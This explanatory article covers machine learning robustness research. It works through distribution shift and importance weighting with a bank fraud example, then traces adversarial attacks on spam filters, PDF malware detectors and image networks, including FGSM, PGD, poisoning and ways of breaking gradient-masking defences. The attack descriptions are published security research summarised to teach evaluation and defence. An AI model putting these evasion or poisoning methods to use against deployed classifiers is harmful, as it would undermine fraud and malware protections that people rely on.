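# Machine learning robustness research and the commercial validation tools built from it

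## Robustness, distribution shift and validation: the terms explained

Machine learning robustness is how well a trained model keeps performing when its inputs differ from the examples it learned from. The difference can arise by accident, as when customers change their habits, or because someone picks inputs to make the model fail. Academic researchers have worked on both problems since the early 2000s. Around 2018, companies began turning the research into products that test models before release and screen their inputs afterwards, and by 2026 these products were part of a wider AI security market. Researchers, vendors and bank supervisors share much of the vocabulary but do not always mean the same thing by it.

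Suppose a bank uses a model to score card transactions for fraud. The model takes in details of each transaction, such as the amount, merchant, time, country and device, and returns a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above some threshold, the bank blocks the payment or sends it to an analyst. The bank trained the model on past transactions with known outcomes, at a time when 10% of transactions came from phones and the rest from shop terminals and computers.

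### What an ordinary test assumes

Before release, the bank keeps some of its labelled transactions out of training and counts the model's mistakes on them. Each transaction has features $x$ and a true label $y$ (fraudulent or honest). The model's answer is $f(x)$, and the loss $L$ measures how bad that answer is. In the simplest case, $L$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The bank wants to know the expected loss over the whole distribution $P$ that its transactions come from. It cannot observe all of $P$, so it estimates the expected loss from the average loss on the held-out sample. If the model makes mistakes on 1.7% of 10,000 held-out transactions, the standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes.

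The estimate is only useful if future transactions also come from $P$. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, treats this as the default assumption for a model that developers train once and then deploy. Suppose the bank's model is wrong on 1% of ordinary transactions and 8% of phone transactions. If phones account for 10% of transactions, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8% = 1.7%. If their share grows to 60% and nothing else changes, the same model's error rate becomes 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 8% = 5.2%, about three times as high. The old held-out set would still give 1.7%, and adding more old transactions would only make that estimate more precise.

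The assumption can also fail before training starts. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease found mainly in older men. It had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it asked university students to donate blood as healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways besides the disease. It would also have scored well on held-out samples from the same two groups, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

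### Three ways for the data to change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Researchers usually classify shifts by which factor of the joint distribution changes, where $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Each definition in *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) holds one factor fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes, but the relation between an input and its label, $p(y \mid x)$, does not. The growth of phone payments is an example if a phone purchase of a given description is still as likely to be fraudulent as before. Statisticians can partly correct for this shift by reweighting the training examples, a method called importance weighting.

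Under **label shift**, the frequency of the labels, $p(y)$, changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. Say a leak of card numbers raises fraud from 1 transaction in 1,000 to 1 in 200, but fraudulent and honest transactions each look the same as before. If the model correctly gave a transaction a 10% chance of fraud before the leak, an identical transaction now has about a 36% chance, so the bank's old threshold is no longer right.

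Under **concept shift**, the relation $p(y \mid x)$ itself changes. The bank might start to count payments as fraud when a caller tricked the customer into making them, so some transactions identical to last year's would now have different labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest kind of shift for any learned model, since the original training data contains no information about the new relation. The usual remedy is newly labelled examples. Concept shift is also hard to notice, because checking the inputs alone can't reveal it if their distribution stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an extreme example in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. No model can be robust to every possible shift, so a claim of robustness needs some assumption about how the data may change.

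These categories are harder to separate in practice than in theory. If the bank never recorded the device, the rise of phones could show up as concept shift, because a transaction with the same recorded features would now carry a different risk. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) allows for such hidden causes by treating the label as a random draw that depends on $x$, whereas older theory often used a fixed function from inputs to labels.

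### Unfamiliar inputs and chosen inputs

Distribution shift concerns a whole stream of data. Researchers call a single input out-of-distribution when the training data contained nothing of its kind. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates inputs that belong to a new class from those that come from a new domain. For the bank, a system test message that is neither a purchase nor a fraud would belong to a new class, while an honest purchase made with a watch would come from a new domain. According to the survey, it is unrealistic to expect one threshold to cleanly divide familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

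An adversarial input is one that someone chose in order to make the model fail. It can look ordinary. A thief who has noticed that the bank blocks night-time purchases above €500 may spend €480 at noon. The honest watch payment, by contrast, is unfamiliar but not an attack. An input can also be both unfamiliar and adversarial. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) cites an attack in which projected images of stop signs and pedestrians, which the designers had not anticipated, made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. The paper also notes that a defender often cannot tell whether a model has received a new kind of input or is under attack.

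Whether a model resists an attack depends on who is attacking. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In the bank example, the thief wants a fraudulent payment to pass as honest and has no interest in making an honest payment look fraudulent. He learns only whether each payment went through, and gets a few attempts before the bank freezes the card. He can choose the amount, the merchant and the hour, but cannot rewrite the cardholder's history. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. By default, the paper assumes a stronger attacker than the thief, one with complete knowledge of the model and its defence, following the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

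It also follows that results from different threat models cannot be compared. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about attack success rates, because the rate for a hidden trigger planted during training measures a different risk from the rate for a patch that only degrades a task. A benchmark is a fixed dataset with a task and a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. A robustness benchmark also fixes the threat model, and Evtimov and colleagues object that real attackers do not stay fixed.

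### Two quantities

Researchers measure robustness to shift as the expected loss on a new distribution $Q$:

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]$$

This is the ordinary test quantity with $Q$ in place of $P$. Robustness to attack has a different form. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, keep the original distribution but let an adversary alter every input before the model receives it. If the adversary may add any change $d$ whose norm, or size, is at most $\varepsilon$, the expected worst-case loss is

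$$R_{\varepsilon}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|d\|\le \varepsilon} L(f(x+d),y)\Big]$$

An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each feature separately, while an $\ell_2$ limit caps the straight-line distance between the original and changed inputs, so a larger change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, $1 - R_\varepsilon$ is the robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model gets right under every allowed change.

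The two quantities are hard to measure for different reasons. Anyone with a few hundred or a few thousand labelled examples from $Q$ can average the loss over them, but on the day of release the bank has no examples from next year and must use substitutes, such as another country's transactions. For the worst case, the bank has the examples but must find the maximum loss for each one, and for most models nobody can compute that maximum exactly. Attack algorithms search for it. When an attack fails, a better one might still have succeeded, so measured robust accuracy is normally an upper limit on the true value.

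Random testing cannot replace a deliberate search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for one deliberately can have better odds.

### Why a model can do well on one and badly on the other

Part of the answer is that the two formulas cover different inputs. The worst-case loss concerns small changes to transactions that the bank already has. A move from 10% to 60% phone transactions is not a small change to any one transaction, so a model could withstand every change of size $\varepsilon$ and still perform badly on phone transactions. *Model-based robust deep learning*, a 2020 paper included in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), makes the same point about image models, that limits on the norm do not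 capture a faulty camera or changes in lighting or weather. Conversely, the bank could retrain on plenty of phone data and have a low average error at 60% phone transactions, while a thief who trims €20 from each purchase still gets under the threshold.

Another, less obvious reason is that protection against attack can make a model worse under shift. A simplified fraud model might have two features on the same scale, where $x_1$ measures how far a purchase departs from the cardholder's habits and $x_2$ measures how unusual the device is. Suppose fraud depends only on $x_1$, but the two features are always equal in the training data. Then the score $x_1$ and the score $\tfrac{1}{2}x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2$ agree on every training and held-out transaction.

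An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can move a linear score by up to $\varepsilon$ times the $\ell_2$ length of its weights. That is $\varepsilon$ for the score that uses habits alone and about $0.71\varepsilon$ for the averaged score, since the attacker has to spread the budget over two features. The averaged score is therefore better by the worst-case measure. But when honest customers start paying with new phones, their transactions have $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The score based on habits stays at 0, while the averaged score rises to one half, so the bank may stop an honest payment.

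A feature like $x_2$ that correlates with the label in training but does not determine it is called spurious. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this effect in linear regression. Training against $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacks increased reliance on spurious features, while training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the real ones. They also found that twenty image classifiers trained to resist attacks relied more on image backgrounds than ordinarily trained classifiers did.

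The trade-off does not always hold. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found that training on $\ell_\infty$-perturbed data could improve performance under shift when the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label. The gain persisted even when the correlation was very strong, if the real feature was easy enough to learn. Their evidence comes from linear classifiers and synthetic data, so it is more useful for showing that exceptions exist than for predicting which large models will benefit.

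In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models trained for ImageNet, a standard photograph-labelling task, under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, was at most a weak predictor of robustness to the natural shifts they had available. This broader evidence suggests that the two are weakly related rather than always opposed, so a buyer cannot reliably infer one from the other.

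### Testing, validation and risk management

Neither formula includes what the bank does with the score. In its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes testing as a specified, repeatable procedure that determines measurable characteristics of a system. Counting mistakes on 10,000 transactions is a test. Verification checks a system against its specification. Validation checks whether the system meets the requirements of an intended use, so whoever does it has to know the use and its setting. These definitions are still provisional. NIST asked for comments on how to define the terms when it published the draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026.

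Suppose the fraud model raises a false alarm on 1% of honest transactions. At a bank with a million transactions a day, that makes about 10,000 false alarms. If the bank's analysts can review only 2,000 cases a day, the model is unfit for the job, whatever its test score. A bank with the same team but a tenth of the transactions would get about 1,000 false alarms a day and could accept the model. In *Machine Learning Robustness*, an introduction for non-technical managers, Woods (2022) recommends setting the balance of errors separately for each model, and gives false fraud alerts that swamp a team as one reason.

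Risk departments use the word robustness more loosely than researchers do. Researchers state a $Q$ or an $\varepsilon$ with their claims. The international standard that NIST quotes in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", without specifying them. Someone has to choose those circumstances before a test result can support validation.

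Model risk management deals with the possibility that the model will be wrong anyway. The bank decides how large a payment the model may approve on its own, who watches the error rate as phone use grows, and what replaces the model if it fails. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US bank regulators issued in April 2026, ties the size of the risk to the model's assumptions, complexity and data, and to how much business depends on its output and for what purpose. Under that guidance, even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. Using the fraud score to decide which customers should lose their accounts would be an example.

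## Changing data and spam filters, 2000 to 2013

Robustness research has two separate origins. In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira showed how to correct a model when its new inputs no longer resemble its training data. From 2004, computer scientists working on spam filters studied inputs that an opponent had rewritten to get past the model. A bank with a fraud model has both problems, but for over a decade mostly different people worked on them, using different mathematics.

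### Importance weighting

Shimodaira's correction is for covariate shift. If phone payments have become four times as common, each old phone payment should count four times as much. With $p(x)$ for the frequency of an input in the old data and $q(x)$ for its frequency in the new data, the weight is $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$, and

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[w(x)\,L(f(x),y)\big]$$

The bank has no labelled examples from the new distribution, but the right side needs only the old ones and the weights.

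Suppose transactions made on phones rise from 10% to 40% of a bank's total, and its model makes mistakes on 7% of phone transactions and 2% of the others. The expected error rises from 2.5% to 4.0%. The bank can estimate the new error from old held-out transactions, and it only has to count phones in the new data to set the weights. These are 0.4/0.1 = 4 for phone transactions and 0.6/0.9 ≈ 0.67 for the rest. Among 10,000 old transactions, the bank would find about 70 mistakes on phones and 180 elsewhere, which gives 2.5% if every mistake counts equally. With the weights, the total is 70 × 4 + 180 × 0.67 ≈ 400, or 4.0%.

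The bank can also use the weights in training, but whether that helps depends on the model. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, credits Shimodaira with the first analysis of this point: if the model's form can express the true relation, the same parameters are best for every input distribution, so weighting is unnecessary. But if the bank fits a straight line to a curved relation, the best line depends on where most of the data lies, and the weights move the fit towards the new customers.

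Large weights make the estimate noisy. If phones had made up only 0.1% of the old transactions, the held-out set would contain about ten phone transactions, each with a weight of 400, and one more or one fewer mistake among them would change the estimate by four percentage points. If the old data had contained no phone transactions, the weight could not be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Reweighting cannot provide information about a kind of transaction that the bank has never recorded.

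The method also fails, with less warning, if the relation between input and label changes. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary phone purchases and the error rate on those purchases climbs to 15%, the true overall error rises to 7.2%, but the weighted estimate stays at 4.0%.

Even when covariate shift is the right assumption, the bank has to estimate the weights, which is easy for one feature with two values but hard for hundreds of features. According to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, estimating the two densities separately and dividing one by the other tends to work poorly because density estimation is itself hard. The paper's method estimates the ratio directly.

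### A bound on the new error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, dropped the assumption that the labelling rule stays the same. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from the mail of existing users and now has to serve a new one. Nobody is trying to fool it, but the new user gets different mail. They call the old setting the source, $S$, and the new one the target, $T$. For every classifier $h$ in the set $H$ that the learner can choose from, they proved that

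$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the error on the source, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The term $d_{H\Delta H}$ uses the classifiers in $H$ to measure how far apart the source and target inputs are. Any two classifiers in $H$ disagree on some fraction of the source inputs and some fraction of the target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions over all pairs of classifiers.

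The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in $H$ can reach. It is small if one classifier works well on both the source and target data.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier. On the target, the error of $h$ is at most the joint classifier's error plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence. Their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their errors there.

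A bank can estimate the divergence without labels. It marks old transactions 0 and new ones 1, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The estimate ranges from near zero, when the classifier does no better than chance, to a maximum of 2, when it separates them perfectly. Finding the best such classifier is usually computationally intractable, so researchers settle for a good one.

The bound can be very loose. In the phone example, the share of phones changed by 30 percentage points, so the divergence term can be as large as 30 points, but the actual error rose by 1.5 points. A version for finite samples adds another term. For a fairly simple $H$ (its VC dimension, the standard measure of complexity, is 10) and 10,000 unlabelled transactions from each period, that term alone is about 57 points at 95% confidence.

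The bound is more useful as a list of conditions for low error on new data. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the new data, the divergence is zero, but every classifier's errors on the old and new data add up to 1, so $\lambda$ is 1. The bank cannot estimate $\lambda$ without labelled examples from the new period. Low error on old data and a close match between old and new inputs therefore do not guarantee low error now.

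Ben-David and colleagues also covered the case where a few labels are available for the new data. They minimise a weighted sum of the errors on old and new data, and choose the weights based on the divergence between the two and the size of each sample. In a sentiment classification task, intermediate weights did better than using only old data, using only new data, or weighting every example equally.

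### Datasets that a classifier can recognise

*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) applied much the same old-versus-new comparison to photographs. Torralba and Efros trained a classifier to name the dataset an image came from, using 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known object recognition datasets. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, partly because some datasets had more city streets and others more single objects. But a classifier trained on images from five datasets, cropped to show only cars, still reached 61%, against 20% for guessing. One dataset tended to show cars from the side, and another had many racing cars.

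They then trained car classifiers on each of six datasets and tested them on all six. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks the images with cars above the others. The mean score was 53.4% on the classifier's own dataset and 27.5% on the other five. Classifiers trained on Caltech-101 had the best score on their own dataset but fell from 96.9% to 26.7% on the others, while those trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2% to 32.6%.

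Some of these differences reflect how hard each test set is. Person classifiers trained on ImageNet scored higher on the other datasets than on ImageNet, partly because two of the others were easy. Still, scores fell by about half on average when classifiers were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, even though most of the datasets came from the internet and served roughly the same purpose. Torralba and Efros complained that almost no papers tested across datasets, and they later kept a public list of the few that did. In a follow-up, *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias* (2012), Khosla, Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the problem in training by learning one set of weights common to all datasets and a separate bias for each.

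### Spam as a game

In all of this work, the new data is the same whatever model the developer chooses, but spammers change their messages in response to the filter. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that existing methods for handling changing data allowed for change over time, but not for change in response to the classifier. If a developer retrains a filter on last month's spam, spammers will adapt next month's spam to the retrained filter. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning, dates the field from the 2004 paper.

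The usual filter of the time, naive Bayes, gives every word a score, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. It blocks a message when the total passes a threshold. The spammer wants to bring the total back under the threshold with as little loss as possible. Dalvi and colleagues wrote this as an optimisation problem with payoffs for both sides. In their simplest scenario, a spam message that got through was worth 20 points to the spammer and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer could add up to 20 words without a net loss.

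Dalvi and colleagues tested spam filters on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the spam messages, and it missed all 481 once the spammer added words. They then built a filter that accounted for the spammer's changes. For each incoming message, it identified which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into that message, and counted their probability as evidence of spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail.

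The recovery depends on generous assumptions. The filter's designer knows the spammer's costs and exactly how the spammer will respond to the old filter. The spammer knows the designer's costs but does not know that the filter has changed. When the game ran for more rounds, it never stabilized. Words that spammers had added became signs of spam, so spammers dropped them, and a round later the same words were useful to spammers again.

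Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter. Their attacker can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones get through. The attacker starts with a legitimate message that passes and removes its differences from the intended spam one at a time, keeping each edit that still gets through. They also try replacing two of the remaining differences with a single new one. For filters that add up word scores, Lowd and Meek proved that the final message has at most twice the minimum number of differences from the intended spam needed to pass.

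They tried it on two filters trained on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages. With a list of the 1,000 most common English words, the median attack changed 34 words against one filter and 12 against the other, after about 25,000 and 10,000 test messages respectively. The number of words changed was usually within 17% of the minimum. In 16% to 28% of runs, depending on the filter, the attacker never found a starting point. Sending 10,000 test messages is a lot of work, and the paper doesn't establish whether the result would hold if the filters were retrained frequently. It does show that keeping a filter secret offers limited protection if anyone can query it.

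### A taxonomy of attacks

By 2006, attacks on machine learning varied enough to need a classification. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified them by three properties. An attack is causative if it alters the training data and exploratory if it does not. It is targeted if it concerns particular inputs and indiscriminate if any error serves the attacker's purpose. It violates integrity if it gets something harmful past the system, and availability if it causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable.

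A thief who varies the amount and time of purchases on one stolen card is making an exploratory, targeted attack on integrity. A gang that makes small purchases for months so that the bank's next model learns to accept them is making a causative attack. Someone who triggers so many false alarms that the bank switches the model off is attacking availability. Researchers now usually call causative attacks "poisoning" and attacks on a finished model "evasion".

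Barreno and colleagues also calculated how much data an attacker needs for one simple poisoning attack. Their detector accepts any point within a fixed radius of the average of past data, and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker who controls all the new data can place points at the edge and gradually move the centre. If the detector starts with $N$ clean points, moving the centre by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ attack points, which is about 1.7 times the clean data for one radius and 6.4 times for two. Real detectors are more complicated, but the calculation gives a reason to value a large stock of trusted data.

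They also warned against judging an algorithm by its performance under one type of attack, since attackers would then devise types the evaluation had not covered.

### Following the gradient

The early spam attacks relied on filters that simply add up word scores. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, gave a method for any model with a smooth score, including neural networks. If $g(x)$ is the model's score for "malicious" and $x_0$ is the attacker's original file, the attacker looks for

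$$x^* = \arg\min_x\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

The attack uses the gradient of $g$ to find the direction in which small changes lower the score fastest. It takes a small step that way, moves back inside the limit $d_{\max}$ if it has gone too far, and repeats until the score stops falling. This is the same worst-case search as in the robust loss of the previous section, written in different notation. An attacker without access to the model can collect similar data, train a substitute model on it, and attack the substitute.

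The test case was malware in PDF files. The models counted occurrences of about 100 keywords in each file, and the attacker could only add keywords because deleting content tends to break a PDF. With the models set to raise false alarms on 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always evaded a linear model. Attacks developed using a substitute model trained on only 100 files did nearly as well.

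Neural networks at first looked much more robust because their scores were almost flat in many places, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, the attack succeeded far more often, which showed that the apparent robustness had come from a weakness in the attack. Evaluations of deep networks ran into the same problem a few years later. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) notes that other researchers used the same formulation to attack image recognition by deep networks.

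### Why the two groups rarely met

Spam filtering was an example in research on both distribution shift and adversarial attacks, but the two fields used different tools because they asked different questions. If the new distribution is fixed, researchers can naturally work with averages and ratios of probabilities and ask how much data they need to estimate them. Past frequencies are a weak guide when an opponent studies the model before choosing the input, so it makes more sense to reason about costs and search for the worst case.

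The groups also published in different places. Shimodaira wrote for statisticians, Torralba and Efros for a computer vision conference, and Barreno and colleagues for a computer security symposium. None of the four security papers above cites Shimodaira, and Biggio and colleagues do not cite Ben-David and colleagues either. Torralba and Efros cite no work on adversaries. The groups had some contact through the book *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, whose contributors include Shimodaira and Ben-David as well as Michael Brückner and Tobias Scheffer, who modelled spam filtering as a game.

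The drift tests that vendors now sell came from the work on shift. They compare old inputs with new ones and need no labels, so software can run them every day. Vendors also adopted the practice of attacking a model before release, which came from the security work. Biggio and Roli recommend first stating a threat model and then plotting accuracy as the attack grows stronger, because the model that is most accurate on clean data may lose accuracy fastest.

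## Adversarial examples in deep networks, 2013 to 2020

The attack on PDF malware models followed the gradient of the model's score. In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues at Google, New York University and elsewhere used a similar method on image-recognition networks. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), they found that changes people could hardly see could make a network misclassify every image they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

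They took an image $x$, with pixel values between 0 and 1, and a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$, adjusting the weight until the network gave that label. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled every photograph in a series "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.65% of the brightness range.

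Random noise reduces accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, deliberate changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

The altered images also fooled networks they were not made for, though less reliably. Images that Szegedy and colleagues made to fool one small MNIST network caused errors 20% of the time on another with smaller layers, while stronger random noise caused none. Some images transferred between networks trained on separate halves of the data. An attacker who can't see the target model can therefore develop an attack on a substitute, as the PDF researchers had found.

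### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation for why such small changes matter. Suppose a model's score is the weighted sum $w^\top x$, and an attacker may change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds $\varepsilon$ wherever the weight is positive and subtracts it wherever the weight is negative. With $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, the new score is

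$$w^\top\big(x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)\big)=w^\top x+\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = w^\top x+\varepsilon m n$$

With a fixed limit on the change to each input value, the total effect on the score grows with the number of values. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. The usual limit is 8/255, or eight steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. If the weights average 0.01 in absolute value, the score can change by up to 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

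Lowering the score for the correct class by 0.96 is often enough to change the answer. Under the usual logistic formula, a score of 0.5 means a probability of 62%, and the attack reduces that to 39%. If the attacker instead moved each input value up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. With weights of equal size, the score would typically shift by about 0.017, less than a fiftieth as much.

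A deep network has no single list of weights from input to score, but it does have a gradient, which describes how the loss responds to a small change in each input value. Goodfellow and colleagues used the sign of the gradient in place of the sign of the weights:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation per image, whereas the earlier method had to solve an optimisation problem. On MNIST, with a limit of 0.25 on the change to each pixel, it caused a maxout network to misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. A similar network on CIFAR-10 misclassified 87% of images with a limit of 0.1, about three times the limit that later became standard.

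The attack's success does not prove the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how the output of real networks changes along a line from the original image to the altered one. If the linear explanation were right, both images should lie in the same region where the network behaves as a linear function. They did not, and the networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The calculation above is still correct for linear models and shows how many tiny changes can add up, but deep networks need some further explanation.

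### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

If the loss curves, several small steps should find a worse input than one large step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes several, as the PDF attack did. It starts at a random point within the limit and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x^t),y))\big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ moves any value that has gone too far back to the nearest allowed one. Say a pixel has brightness 100 and the limit is 8, so its allowed range is 92 to 108. If the random start is 103 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, steps of size 2 take the pixel to 105 and 107. The next step would reach 109, so the algorithm sets it to 108. Meanwhile the other pixels also move, and the gradient is computed afresh at every step.

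Researchers also used attacks to train more robust models. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a larger maxout network on a mixture of clean and attacked MNIST images, and the error rate under their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size hardly helped, with error rates of 86% to 90%. But they measured this improvement with the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that when the limit on perturbation size was large, a network trained on one-step attacks could learn their peculiarities and have no resistance to PGD.

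Their own method starts from the worst-case loss in the first section, and looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make it as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\|d\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+d),y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD to find harmful changes, which is the inner maximisation, or the attacker's problem. It then updates the parameters on the altered images with their correct labels, which is a step in the outer minimisation, or the developer's problem. Researchers call this adversarial training. By Danskin's theorem, an update computed at the worst-case input also reduces the worst-case loss under certain conditions. Neural networks do not strictly meet these conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss did fall steadily in practice.

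To check whether PGD came close to the maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together, and they conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would do much better. This is evidence about gradient-based attacks, but it does not prove that PGD comes close to the maximum, since PGD could miss an isolated point with a higher loss.

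On CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel limited to 8/255, their adversarially trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for an ordinarily trained network of the same design. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, an easier task, they reached 98.8% accuracy on clean images and 89.3% under their strongest attack, with a limit of 0.3.

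So the developer lost about eight percentage points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the network still failed on more than half the images under attack. Training also took roughly eight times as many gradient computations, because each update came after seven attack steps. The network had to be large as well. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some assigned every image to the same class.

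### Defences that hid the gradient

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation, and some reported much higher robust accuracy, but most of these results did not last. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven of them depended on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, while staying within the limits the defenders had set.

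A hidden gradient is misleading because it can make an attack fail even though harmful inputs still exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD cannot use it to find a harmful input. But a change of 8/255 can still push many pixels into the next level, and the network itself is as fragile as before. The PDF attack had stalled on flat neural network scores for much the same reason.

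Athalye and colleagues got around this by rounding the pixels as usual when computing the network's answer, but leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but accurate enough for an attack that takes many steps. Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, which made the gradient from any single run unreliable, so the team averaged the gradient over many random alterations. A few defences first ran a long calculation on each image, which made the gradient shrink to almost zero or grow too large to use. The team rewrote the problem in new variables so that the gradient no longer had to be computed through that calculation.

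The new attacks reduced the accuracy of the six broken defences to between 0% and 9%. Some developers had proposed combining their defence with adversarial training, but these figures are for the defence alone. The seventh defence retained 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that did not hide gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One fell to 15%, while the network of Mądry and colleagues retained 47%, in line with their reported result.

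The paper also lists warning signs that a tester can check without inventing a new attack. Something is wrong with the evaluation if a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack, or if an attacker who can't see the model does better than one who can. Random changes within the allowed size should not succeed where the gradient attack fails. If the attacker may change the image without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, because any image can then be turned into any other.

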